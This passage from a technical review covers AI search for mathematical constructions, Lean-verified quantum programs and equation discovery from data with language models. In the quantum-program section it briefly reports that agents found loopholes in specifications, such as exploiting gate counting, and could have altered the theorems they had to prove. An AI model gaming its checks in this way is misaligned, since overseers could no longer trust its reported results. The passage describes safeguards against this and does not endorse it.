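In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that such methods exist, but reply that they are not decompositions of the tensor and cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. Expanding the right side of Winograd's formula, for example, produces y₂x₂ instead of x₂y₂. The two are equal for numbers, but when large matrices are divided into blocks, x₂ and y₂ are themselves matrices and the order of multiplication matters, so the formula gives a wrong answer. A tensor decomposition never swaps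 the order, so it also works on blocks, and on blocks within blocks.

The reply is correct and shows how specific the record is. The saving grows with repeated use. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of the new method need about 12% fewer multiplications than six rounds of the 49-multiplication method. But these are multiplications of complex numbers. If the matrices contain only real numbers, each complex multiplication can require three real ones, so a single round could take up to 144, more than the 64 of the usual method. Additions and moving data also take time on a real computer.

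Later in 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a method with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. It works in any number system that allows division by 2, including the real numbers. That excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For that case, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning, had already found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022.

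### Results that depend on decimals

In some problems the best object has no neat coordinates. One example is an autocorrelation inequality, a problem in analysis that AlphaEvolve worked on. It starts with a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Convolving f with itself measures how much f overlaps with a mirrored copy of itself at every shift. The task is to minimize the ratio of the highest overlap to the square of the area under f. If f has a constant height of 1 on that interval, the area and the highest overlap are both 1/2, so the ratio is 2. The best function previously known had a ratio of 1.5098, and AlphaEvolve found one with a ratio of 1.5053.

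The new function is made of flat steps with decimal heights. Its overlap curve consists of straight pieces, so the highest point must be at a corner, and a computer only has to check the corners. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and the accumulated rounding error is far smaller than the improvement of 0.0045. Anyone who wants certainty can convert the heights to fractions and repeat the calculation exactly.

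Rounding can also break a rule of the problem. AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles into a square of side 1 and raised the sum of their radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358. If rounding leaves two circles overlapping by a billionth, the packing is strictly invalid, but shrinking every radius by a billionth fixes it and reduces the sum by only 0.000000026. Precision matters more when the gain is tiny. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the overlap between two sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924, so an error in the fifth decimal place would be larger than the improvement.

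### How often the search beats the record

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. They suspect that many of the matched results can't be improved.

Six months later, a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues, 2025), applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, found a better one in several, and fell short of it in others. It did best when the score improved smoothly as the search got closer to a solution, and sometimes did poorly when the score didn't.

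They write that experts could probably have found some of the improvements with traditional methods. They see the advantage in scale, because setting up a new problem took a few hours on average and didn't need an expert to supervise every search. For the autocorrelation problem, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a cheap language model many times, for a few dollars. That model couldn't produce the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. The low price makes the method useful, but it also suggests that some records had stood because few people had tried to break them.

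Several of AlphaEvolve's records were soon beaten. One concerned finite sets of integers that have few distinct sums but many distinct differences. AlphaEvolve raised an exponent that measures this imbalance from 1.1446 to 1.1584, using a set of 54,265 integers. Within days, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.17305 with an explicit construction, a larger step than AlphaEvolve's. His set has more than 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ elements, so no computer could list them, and the result depends on formulas that count the sums and differences. Fan Zheng then raised the exponent to 1.173077. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover, another search that uses a language model, lowered the bound to 0.380876.

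### From examples to proofs

Because finding good objects for n = 3, 5 and 7 establishes nothing about n = 11, Georgiev and colleagues also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that work for every n. The evaluator scored each program on a range of values of n, and the researchers hoped the language model would recognise a pattern in the small cases. They found this harder than searching for a single object, but it led to some of their most interesting results.

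A general claim still needs a proof, however many values the evaluator tries. AlphaEvolve's construction for one of these problems, on Nikodym sets, inspired a paper by Tao. A construction for a related problem, which came from an ordinary search for single objects, inspired another. AlphaEvolve supplied an example and a mathematician developed the theory, so other mathematicians can check the argument by reading it.

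Finding an object can also solve only part of a problem. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad among the results of the 67-problem study. The arrangement shows that a certain number of tiles is enough. Proving that no arrangement could use fewer takes a separate argument, which a search for arrangements can't provide.

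For the finite field Kakeya problem, AI systems also produced the proof. The goal is to find a small set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, within a finite grid where lines wrap around at the edges. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, a Gemini system for mathematical reasoning, then proved that it works and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, turned the proof into code for Lean.

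Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A reader has to trust the kernel and check that the Lean statement is what the mathematicians meant, but doesn't have to follow the proof or trust the AI system that wrote it.

### Quantum programs with required proofs

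Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues made proof part of the search in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (November 2026), whereas in the Kakeya work it came afterwards. Their agents, which ran on Gemini 4, had to submit a Lean proof with every program, and programs without a valid proof didn't count.

The study required proofs because the usual evaluator doesn't work for its quantum programs. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and an ordinary computer can simulate only small or specially restricted quantum programs. These programs need up to several thousand qubits, so no ordinary computer can test them and no existing quantum computer is large enough to run them.

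For each task, the researchers first wrote a specification in Lean. It defined what the program had to do and how to calculate its cost, and left blanks for the program, its claimed cost and the proofs. For most tasks, the cost was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that requires many resources on error-corrected quantum computers. The agents could use numerical experiments, simulations or informal reasoning to fill in the blanks. Teams of agents shared verified programs and failed ideas on a wiki and discussed proposals in online conferences every four hours. Across the three scientific simulations, about 39% of the cost reduction came from ideas that one team took from another.

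The agents could edit their own files, so they could have made a task easier by changing the theorem they had to prove. To prevent this, a separate verifier compared each submission with a frozen copy of the specification. It accepted a program only if the theorems and definitions were unchanged, the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's standard axioms, and the claimed cost matched the proved one.

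| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy that an alpha particle loses in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Movement of a molecule's nuclei and electrons after it absorbs light | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

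A fifth task was to search a list with several queries running in parallel. The new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods.

The fusion program uses a shortcut justified by a proof. It calculates the forces correctly only when each point of the simulated grid holds at most two electrons. The Pauli exclusion principle allows no more than two at a point, and the agents proved in Lean that the states covered by the specification obey this limit, so the error never affects them. Together with other changes, this shortcut cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, while each step took 1.42 times as much computation.

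### What the Lean proofs leave open

Each proof establishes that a program meets its specification and uses no more resources than claimed, but the researchers must make sure that the specification describes the right problem. For the enzyme, a specification that covered only the lowest energy level would have accepted a program that computes nothing and always outputs the same number, if that number was close to the correct energy. Shirobokov and colleagues avoided this by requiring one program to estimate every level within a certain range. They also had to revise specifications after agents found loopholes, such as a way to exploit how certain gates were counted.

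The reductions in the table depend on how much computation the earlier methods need, which the researchers calculated from published work and did not prove in Lean. For some tasks they compared their results against a stronger baseline than the published method. For the enzyme task, for instance, they included later improvements that roughly halved the computation required. The arcsine figure is less certain. According to a footnote in the appendix, a recent circuit for one part of the calculation could reduce the earlier method's computation by up to a factor of three, which would lower the reduction from 290 times to about 100 times.

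Most of the arcsine gain also came from ordinary testing, while the agents were still restricting themselves to a type of program that a normal computer can check within seconds. The best program of this type, which they found after they had started to use Lean, has a cost of 415,200. Dropping the restriction made proofs necessary and lowered the cost by a further 11%, to 369,800. The large simulations could never be checked by testing.

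A program can have a proved gate count and still be impractical to run. The fusion simulation needs about 10¹¹ T gates per run, while researchers expect early error-corrected machines to manage around a million operations. The gate counts also leave out some parts of a complete experiment, such as preparing the fuel's initial state.

In one case the proof doesn't provide a complete program. The simulation of the light-absorbing molecule uses more than three million precisely chosen rotations. The agents proved that suitable rotations exist and how many gates they need, but nobody has calculated the rotations themselves. The published method they improved on has the same gap.

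Other projects prove that an algorithm is correct but not that their code matches it. *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm* (2026), also from November, describes a quantum algorithm that is important for breaking encryption. Its developers proved in Lean that the algorithm is correct and how the resources it needs grow with input size. They wrote their implementation in a separate programming tool and relied on numerical tests to check that it matches the algorithm in Lean. Shirobokov and colleagues avoid this particular problem because their proofs apply to the circuit's individual gates.

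## Finding equations from data with language models

Unlike the mathematical objects in the previous section, which had to satisfy exact rules, an equation for experimental data only has to approximately fit the measurements, which contain errors. Many equations can do that, so symbolic regression needs a way to choose between them.

### Error and complexity

Suppose there are n measurements, each pairing an input xᵢ, such as the length of a pendulum, with an output yᵢ, such as its period. Symbolic regression looks for a form f and constants c that minimize

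(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; c))² + λ · K(f).

The first part is the mean squared error. K(f) is the complexity of the form, usually the number of nodes in its tree, where each operation, variable and constant is one node. The number λ determines how much an extra node must reduce the error to be worth adding.

Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, derive a similar trade-off from probability theory. They look for the formula that maximizes the probability of the data given the formula, multiplied by the formula's prior probability, which is lower for complicated formulas. The logarithm of this product is the sum of one term for fit and one for complexity.

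For example, suppose pendulums 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4 metres long have measured periods of 1.02, 1.99, 3.01 and 3.98 seconds. Five candidate equations, each fitted with its best constants, compare as follows.

| Form | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1.23 |
| cL | 3 | 0.45 |
| c√L | 4 | 0.0002 |
| a + bL | 5 | 0.04 |
| a + L(b + L(c + dL)) | 13 | 0 |

The straight line a + bL is ruled out because c√L is both simpler and more accurate. The other four formulas make up the Pareto frontier, the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. Any λ between about 0.00003 and 0.4 selects the square root. A smaller λ selects the last formula, which passes through every point only because it also fits the measurement errors. For a 9-metre pendulum, it predicts a period of 14.7 seconds, when the true period is about 6. A search can also omit λ and return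 the whole frontier for a person to choose from.

Fitting an equation's constants is usually easier than finding its form. The number of possible forms grows exponentially with their size, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. A language model can help find the form because its training data includes scientists' usual descriptions of pendulums, springs and chemical reactions.

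### How LLM-SR works

*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the FunSearch loop to equations. The language model writes a new equation each time, with gaps for its constants, and ordinary numerical software fits the constants. The equation with gaps is called a skeleton, a word that in FunSearch meant the part of the program that the search left unchanged.

The user describes the problem in a sentence, explains what each variable means and supplies a simple starting equation. The language model returns four skeletons, written as short Python functions with at most ten unknown constants. An optimiser sets each skeleton's constants to initial values, such as 1 for every constant, and adjusts them step by step to reduce the mean squared error. The remaining error determines the skeleton's score.

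The islands and prompts work much as they do in FunSearch, except that a skeleton joins its island only if it beats the best score there. The score doesn't penalize complexity. The equations stay simple only because they can have at most ten constants and because the method, like FunSearch, favors short code when choosing examples for the prompt.

### A damped oscillator

One of the tests concerned a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that gradually loses energy to friction. Shojaee and colleagues invented an unusual one, so that the language model could not know its equation from a textbook, and simulated its motion. Its acceleration at time t, with position x and velocity v, is

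0.3 sin(t) − 0.5v³ − xv − 5x·exp(0.5x).

The first term is a push from outside, the next two depend on the velocity, and the last pulls the weight back to the centre. The language model, GPT-3.5, received a description of the problem and a linear starting equation. The periodic push appeared early in the search and the more complicated terms later. Written as code, the form of the final equation is roughly this:

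```
def equation(t, x, v, params):
    driving   = params[0] * sin(params[1] * t)
    damping   = params[2] * v**3 + params[3] * x * v
    restoring = params[4] * (1 - exp(params[5] * x))
    return driving - damping + restoring
```

The simulation starts at t = 0 with x and v both equal to 0.5, where the true acceleration is −3.52. With every constant set to 1, the function returns −1.02. With the fitted constants (0.3, 1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 1), the function returns −3.56.

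Three of the four terms are now correct. The fourth is 5(1 − exp(x)) instead of −5x·exp(0.5x). The two are almost the same near x = 0, where both are close to −5x − 2.5x². They differ by 1% at x = 0.5 and by 18% at x = 2. At x = 6, the fitted term is more than three times as large in magnitude as the correct one.

The data gave little sign of this mistake. Shojaee and colleagues measure error relative to the variance of the data, so a formula that always predicts the average scores 1 and a perfect formula scores 0. With GPT-3.5, LLM-SR had an error of about 0.0000002 on this oscillator. Such a small error suggests the weight stayed close to the centre most of the time, where the two terms are hard to tell apart. A scientist who used the equation for much larger swings would get wrong answers.

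Shojaee and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The error rose to 0.38 when the language model had to write the constants itself, and to 0.10 when it got no feedback from earlier attempts. Removing the problem description raised it only to 0.00005. PySR, a leading genetic programming tool for symbolic regression, had an error of 0.0002, and a version of FunSearch adapted to the task had an error of 0.72. Language models seem to be much better at guessing the form of an equation than its constants, and LLM-SR depends on separating these two tasks.

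It also needed only about 2,500 rounds, compared with more than two million for PySR, though each round with a language model takes much more compute.

### LaSR and its library of concepts

LaSR, a system by Grayeli and colleagues, does most of its search with PySR, which applies genetic programming to several populations of formulas and fits their constants. LaSR occasionally replaces one of PySR's random changes with a suggestion from a language model, and did so 1% of the time in the main experiment.

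The suggestions draw on a library of concepts, which are short statements in English about what good formulas have in common. After each round, LaSR collects the formulas with the best trade-offs between error and complexity, along with some of the worst formulas, and prompts the language model to describe how the good ones differ. LaSR adds the answer to the library and includes a few of the library's concepts in later prompts. The model also combines old concepts into new ones.

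The concepts are easy to read but often vague. In a search for the electric field of a dipole, a pair of opposite charges, an early concept was that the good formulas worked because of functions such as the sine, with a link to waves. A later one was that good formulas balance multiplication, division and trigonometry. LaSR found the exact formula within 40 rounds, while PySR returned an accurate one with many unnecessary terms. But a physicist would learn little from the library of concepts, and Grayeli and colleagues warn that a concept can help the search by accident and then mislead a scientist who reads it.

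Concepts may be most useful for ruling out unpromising programs. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to mathematical problems such as circle packing. The system organises concepts in a tree and compares how often each occurs in good and bad programs. It improved faster than searches that chose parents by score alone, largely because it learned which concepts to avoid.

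Grayeli and colleagues tested LaSR on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression. PySR recovered 59 of them exactly. The paper reports 72 for LaSR in its results section but 66 in its introduction. One experiment, which ran four versions of LaSR in turn, each only on the equations the earlier versions had missed, also solved 72 in total, so 66 may be closer to what a single version can do. PySR solved no more equations when given the same repeated attempts.

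### Famous laws in the training data

Scores on the Feynman equations are weak evidence of discovery because textbooks and websites have printed these equations many times. Shojaee and colleagues give the example of the brightness of two overlapping beams of light, which is I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂)cos(δ), where I₁ and I₂ are the intensities of the beams and δ is the phase difference between them. GPT-3.5 wrote the right form at the first attempt, with gaps only for the constants, using a description of the problem and the names of the variables but none of the data.

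On the Feynman problems as a whole, LLM-SR reached low errors in fewer than 20 rounds, much sooner than on the invented oscillators. The Feynman equations were also much easier for another language model, Mixtral, to predict from their descriptions than the invented equations were.

It is difficult to tell whether a language model is applying useful knowledge or recalling the answer. LaSR did substantially worse on the Feynman equations when Grayeli and colleagues removed the variable names. A variable called θ is probably an angle, which makes a sine or cosine more likely, and a human scientist would reason the same way. But the names may also help the model recognise a particular equation and repeat it.

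To rule out recall, Grayeli and colleagues tested LaSR and PySR on 41 strange equations they had made up, with meaningless variable names. LaSR scored an R² of 0.913 on test data and PySR 0.070, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average. The language model therefore helped even without an equation to remember. R² measures only the quality of the predictions, so these scores don't show that LaSR found the original formulas.

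### How LLM-SRBench makes recall harder

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of 239 problems on which a memorised formula should help less.

The first 111 problems rearrange the Feynman equations. For example, one equation gives the energy of an oscillator as E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x². The benchmark makes energy an input and mass the unknown, so the answer becomes m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)x²), which rarely appears in textbooks. Rearranging 100 equations in this way gave 471 candidates. The developers dropped 53 that they could not solve for the new variable and 307 that were much longer than the originals, because they wanted the problems to be unfamiliar and not just complicated.

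The other 128 problems come from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and combine standard terms with invented ones. In one chemistry problem, a substance with concentration A reacts at the rate −kA² + qA²/(βA⁴ + 1), where the first term is standard and the second is invented. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest the terms and judge whether each combination was new, and had two experts check that the results were plausible. For these problems, they also held back data from outside the range used in the search, such as the last 500 of 5,000 time points.

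These measures make recall harder but do not rule it out. GPT-4o-mini still wrote the right form for 7% of the rearranged equations when given no data. *A-SR* (2026), which describes a newer search system, points out that a rearranged equation can keep recognisable patterns and that the problem description can give hints. The invented terms are also few, and in chemistry the same seven recur across the 36 problems. The equations have been public since 2025, so newer language models may have seen them in training.

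### What counts as success

A strict test is whether the proposed formula matches the original, but equivalent forms such as x² + x and x(x + 1) should count as a match. Shojaee and colleagues therefore replace the constants with placeholders and ask GPT-4o whether the two formulas have the same mathematical form. They call the share of matches symbolic accuracy. Two of them checked 130 cases by hand, and GPT-4o's answer matched theirs in 123.

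Symbolic accuracy ignores the values of the constants. For the pendulum, 3√L would pass even though the periods it predicts are 50% too long. The benchmark therefore also measures numerical accuracy, which requires every prediction on the test data to be within 10% of the true value.

The table shows both measures in percent, with symbolic accuracy first. For LLM-SR and LaSR, each figure is the best of the results from three small language models.

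| Problems | LLM-SR | LaSR | PySR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 31.5 / 39.6 | 12.6 / 50.5 | 8.1 / 56.8 |
| Chemistry | 11.1 / 66.7 | 2.8 / 38.9 | 0 / 41.7 |
| Biology | 25.3 / 58.3 | 8.3 / 20.8 | 0 / 25.0 |
| Physics with invented terms | 9.9 / 36.4 | 9.9 / 31.8 | 4.5 / 29.6 |
| Materials science | 20.2 / 88.3 | 28.1 / 72.0 | 0 / 68.0 |

On the rearranged equations, LLM-SR is best at finding the right form but worst at predicting the data, while PySR, which uses no language model, is best at predicting the data and worst at finding the form. In materials science, LaSR leads on form and LLM-SR on predictions. PySR's formulas predict well for 68% of the materials problems, but none of them has the right form.

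An engineer who only needs predictions within the measured range can use any accurate formula, even one with the wrong terms. For a scientist who wants to understand a mechanism, such a formula may be worse than none, because it suggests causes that don't exist. The right form also helps with prediction outside the measured range. Across the methods and language models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, those with higher symbolic accuracy also tended to predict the held-back data better.

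### Scores since 2025

Several systems from 2026 report much higher numerical accuracy. *InsightSR* (2026) reports 80.2% on the rearranged equations, using Qwen 3.5, a newer and larger language model than those in the original study. It lists LaSR's 50.5% as the previous best, although PySR had already reached 56.8%. On the problems with invented terms, its results are close to LLM-SR's best from 2025. It matches LLM-SR's 66.7% in chemistry, scores slightly higher in physics and materials science, and scores lower in biology (50.0% against 58.3%). Each subject has so few problems that these gaps amount to one or two problems.

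The progress is therefore concentrated on equations from well-known physics. The newer model could have done better by recognising more of them, but a better search could have the same effect, and PySR's good result shows that these problems can be solved without recall. *InsightSR* also recovers 95% of the original Feynman equations, but for the reasons above this is weak evidence that it can discover new ones.

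*MOT-SR* (2026) provides better evidence that search methods have improved. It reports 86.1% accuracy on the chemistry problems, which would be 31 out of 36. It used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, two of the models from the original study, so a stronger language model can't explain the gain.

A tolerance of 10% is also loose. In the oscillator example, the incorrect term stays within 10% of the true one up to a displacement of about 1.5. That limit would fall to about 0.5 at a tolerance of 1%, and to about 0.15 at 0.1%. *RISR* (2026) uses the two stricter tolerances, so a formula with the wrong terms is less likely to pass.

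Finding the right form of an equation remains difficult. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and found symbolic accuracy below 10% for the methods it compared, far below the 31.5% from 2025. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two studies differ in more than the judge, so the lower figures don't show that equation discovery has got worse. The judge can also be wrong. The developers read its records and found that it often changed the constants of the correct equation before comparing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, concludes that equation discovery by language models is "far from solved".

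### New equations for real data

All these benchmarks use problems whose answers are already known. Scientists have used PySR on open questions in cosmology, economics and climate modelling, but there are fewer such cases for searches with language models.

Shojaee and colleagues used LLM-SR on measurements of how an aluminium alloy stretches under load at six temperatures from 20°C to 300°C. No accepted formula covers this behaviour, so the language model could not simply recall one. They kept the 200°C data out of the search and used it as a test. LLM-SR's equation had a normalised error of 0.052 with GPT-3.5 and 0.095 with Mixtral, compared with 0.130 for PySR. This is a fair test of prediction, but it is made easier by the fact that 200°C lies between temperatures used in the search. It can't show whether the equation's terms correspond to physical processes in the metal.

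Grayeli and colleagues looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from facts such as its size and the length of its training. They ran LaSR overnight on results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The equation it found was

score = A / (training steps / B)^shots + E,

where "shots" is the number of worked examples in the prompt and A, B and E are constants. On 10,763 held-out results, its mean squared error was 0.0360. The well-known Chinchilla formula, with five constants instead of three, had 0.0361, and a single constant had 0.093. The difference between the two formulas is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the new equation is simpler but not more accurate.

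Because the result is a formula, readers can check it for problems that its low average error doesn't reveal. With no examples in the prompt, the exponent is 0, and any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, so the score is A + E for every model, however long it was trained. That can't be right as a general law, since more training normally improves a model's answers even without examples.

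## Trained neural networks that guide equation search

The language models in the previous section suggest equations from what they learned from text. Other networks guide the search after learning from numbers, either the measurements themselves or the outputs of millions of made-up equations. The network only affects which equations the search tries and in what order. Ordinary software fits the constants and compares each equation with the data. The result is a formula, and the user can then discard the network.

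### A stand-in for the data

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) used a neural network to break hard problems into easier ones. The method first tries fitting polynomials and testing every possible formula in order of length, but testing every formula soon becomes impractical as the formulas get longer.

Many laws of physics, however, have parts with fewer variables. *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) illustrates AI Feynman with the law for heat flow through the wall of a pipe. The flow is proportional to L(T₁ − T₂)/ln(r₁/r₂), where L is the length of the pipe, T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the inner and outer surfaces, and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The formula depends only on the difference between the temperatures and the ratio of the radii, so its five variables can be reduced to three. It is also a product of two parts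 that share no variables, L(T₁ − T₂) and 1/ln(r₁/r₂).

To discover this from data, AI Feynman has to compare values at points it chooses. For example, it can raise both temperatures by the same amount and check whether the heat flow changes. The measurements rarely include both points, so AI Feynman trains a network on the measurements and uses the network's predictions for the missing values. In the experiments, the network's error was between 0.001% and 0.1% of the typical size of the output.

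A function of two variables is separable into a product if, for every x and y,

f(x, y) = f(x, c₂) · f(c₁, y) / f(c₁, c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the average values of x and y. Suppose the unknown function is x²(y + 1) and both averages are 3. At x = 2 and y = 4, the left side is 4 × 5 = 20. The right side is 16 × 45 / 36, which is also 20, and the two sides agree at every other point as well. For the function x² + y, the left side is 8 and the right side is 7 × 13 / 12, or about 7.58. If x and y are spread evenly between 1 and 5, the typical mismatch is about 5% of the typical size of this function.

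Because the network is never exact, AI Feynman accepts a split if the typical mismatch is less than ten times the network's error. With an error of 0.01%, the limit is 0.1%, so x² + y fails the test for products. It passes a similar test for sums, because 7 + 13 − 12 = 8.

After splitting x²(y + 1), AI Feynman looks for a formula for f(x, 3), which has only one variable, and finds 4x². It then divides the original data by x², which leaves y + 1. The first step is close to distillation because the values of f(x, 3) come from the network, but the second step uses the original measurements.

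Udrescu and Tegmark created the benchmark of 100 Feynman equations. Their method, AI Feynman, recovered all of them, compared with about 70 for Eureqa. Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on these equations, so a better test is the 20 harder equations they selected from other physics books after the tuning. AI Feynman recovered 18 of these and Eureqa recovered 3.

Polynomials or short formulas solved most of the 100 equations without the network, with as few as ten data points. The complicated equations required the network, which needed more and cleaner data. Newton's law of gravitation, written with nine variables, required a million data points, and the method failed once the noise reached 0.01%.

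### A network that writes equations

*Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time, whereas the network in AI Feynman never proposes a formula. For example, sin(cx)/log(y) becomes the sequence ÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y. Each operation takes a known number of inputs, so software can rebuild the formula from the sequence. At every step, the network gives each symbol a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. The software also sets some probabilities to zero, for example to prevent a sine inside another sine.

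An optimiser then fits the constants, and the formula receives a reward of 1/(1 + e), where e is its typical error divided by the standard deviation of the data. A perfect formula receives 1, and one that always predicts the average receives 0.5.

The network starts untrained for every new dataset and learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights so that formulas with high rewards become more likely. The standard goal is to maximize the average reward,

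J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, τ for a formula it writes and R(τ) for that formula's reward. This is the right goal for a robot that has to walk well every time. In symbolic regression, however, the user keeps only the best formula and doesn't care how bad the others are.

Suppose one network always writes formulas with a reward of 0.8. Another writes formulas with a reward of 0.3 in 99 cases out of 100, and the correct formula in the other. The average rewards are 0.8 and 0.307, so the standard goal favours the first network, even though only the second ever finds the correct formula, about ten times in 1,000 attempts.

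Petersen and colleagues therefore maximize the average over only the best formulas:

J(θ; ε) = E[R(τ) | R(τ) ≥ R_ε(θ)],

where R_ε(θ) is the reward that only the top fraction ε of the network's formulas reach. With ε = 1%, the two networks in the example score 0.8 and 1. They call this objective risk-seeking, because it accepts worse results on average in return for a better best result.

In practice, the network writes a batch of N formulas, and the training software estimates the direction in which to change the weights as

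(1/εN) Σ (R(τᵢ) − R_ε) ∇ log p(τᵢ | θ),

where the sum includes only the formulas with a reward of at least R_ε, and p(τᵢ | θ) is the probability that the network writes formula τᵢ. If the batch has 1,000 formulas and ε is 5%, the update ignores 950 of them. It makes the other 50 more likely, and the further a formula's reward is above the threshold, the stronger the push.

Petersen and colleagues tested this on the 12 Nguyen equations, an older benchmark of short formulas, with 100 runs per equation. The risk-seeking version recovered the exact equation in 83.6% of runs, Eureqa in 73.9%, an ordinary genetic programming tool in 60.1%, and the standard version in 46.7%. When the answer was √x, the standard version ended with the higher average reward but found the answer in only 5% of runs, compared with 96% for the risk-seeking version.

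They also tried a simpler alternative that stores the best formulas found so far and trains the network to imitate them. It reached 75.2%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning from the best formulas rather than from the particular objective.

### Networks trained on equations in advance

Deep symbolic regression starts from scratch on each dataset, and each of these runs scored two million formulas. A pretrained network does most of the computation in advance. According to *SymFormer* (2022), training such a network takes days, but the trained network then needs only seconds to suggest a formula for a new dataset.

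*Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (2021) introduced NeSymReS, the first large system of this kind. Software generates a random equation, such as c₁ sin(c₂x) + c₃, chooses values for its constants and calculates the output at a set of points. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives the points and outputs and learns to predict the equation's form. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that the training set contains 100 million equations. For a new dataset, the transformer writes several likely forms and an optimiser fits their constants.

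The optimiser needs starting values, and bad ones can make an equation with the correct form fit badly. If the data follow sin(10x), an optimiser that starts from sin(x) can get stuck, because the error rises and falls many times as the coefficient goes from 1 to 10. *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer to predict the constants along with the form. Even a rough prediction, such as 9.8, gives the optimiser a good starting value.

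These transformers receive no variable names or descriptions, so they can't recognise a famous law by its wording, as a language model can. They also get no feedback on the formulas they suggest. If the first formula from NeSymReS is completely wrong, the system can only draw another from the same network, and the failure doesn't change later suggestions.

Later systems add this feedback while they work on a dataset. TPSR, from *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (2023), combines a pretrained transformer with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Before it chooses a symbol, TPSR completes the formula in several ways, scores the results on the data and concentrates on the beginnings that led to good scores. uDSR combines pretrained transformers with genetic programming and linear models, and breaks the problem into smaller ones.

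### SRBench

Developers usually test their methods on problems they chose themselves. SRBench is a shared benchmark for independent comparisons. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of its 2021 edition, which tested 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems. The correct equation was known for 130 of these problems, most of them Feynman equations. A formula counted as correct if it differed from the true one only by a constant term or constant factor.

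Without noise, AI Feynman found the correct equation 53% of the time, and the next best method, a form of genetic programming, 27%. At the highest of the four noise levels, deep symbolic regression and three genetic programming methods overtook AI Feynman. AI Feynman also predicted poorly on the 122 problems without a known equation, which included real data on health and business. La Cava and colleagues suggest that few of these problems have the symmetries AI Feynman was designed to exploit. Operon, which uses genetic programming, was the most accurate method on these problems. On the problems with known equations, however, it often produced formulas that predicted almost perfectly but had the wrong form.

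These results are now mainly of historical interest, and Cava Lab asks researchers on its *SRBench* website to use the 2025 edition for comparisons. For that edition, *Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods, including NeSymReS, the transformer by Kamienny and colleagues, TPSR and uDSR. Each method ran 30 times on each of 24 datasets.

No method was best on every dataset. On the 12 datasets without a known equation, Imai Aldeia and colleagues name three genetic programming methods, Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, among the highest-scoring methods. They observe that most of the best methods optimise each formula's constants during the search. The comparison may be slightly unfair to some networks, because NeSymReS stopped long before its time limit.

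The other 12 datasets were small sets of measurements or simulated data with added noise, and ten of them had a known law. Only one of the 25 methods, an evolutionary method called ITEA, recovered any of these laws, and it recovered only Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. The other methods' formulas were either longer and more accurate than the known law or shorter and less accurate. Some of the longer ones probably fitted the noise.

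### Results from 2026

On *ERBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, PySR recovered about 30% of the equations, while five other methods, including the transformer by Kamienny and colleagues, recovered almost none. PySR's recovery rate fell as noise increased, but equation complexity was a bigger obstacle.

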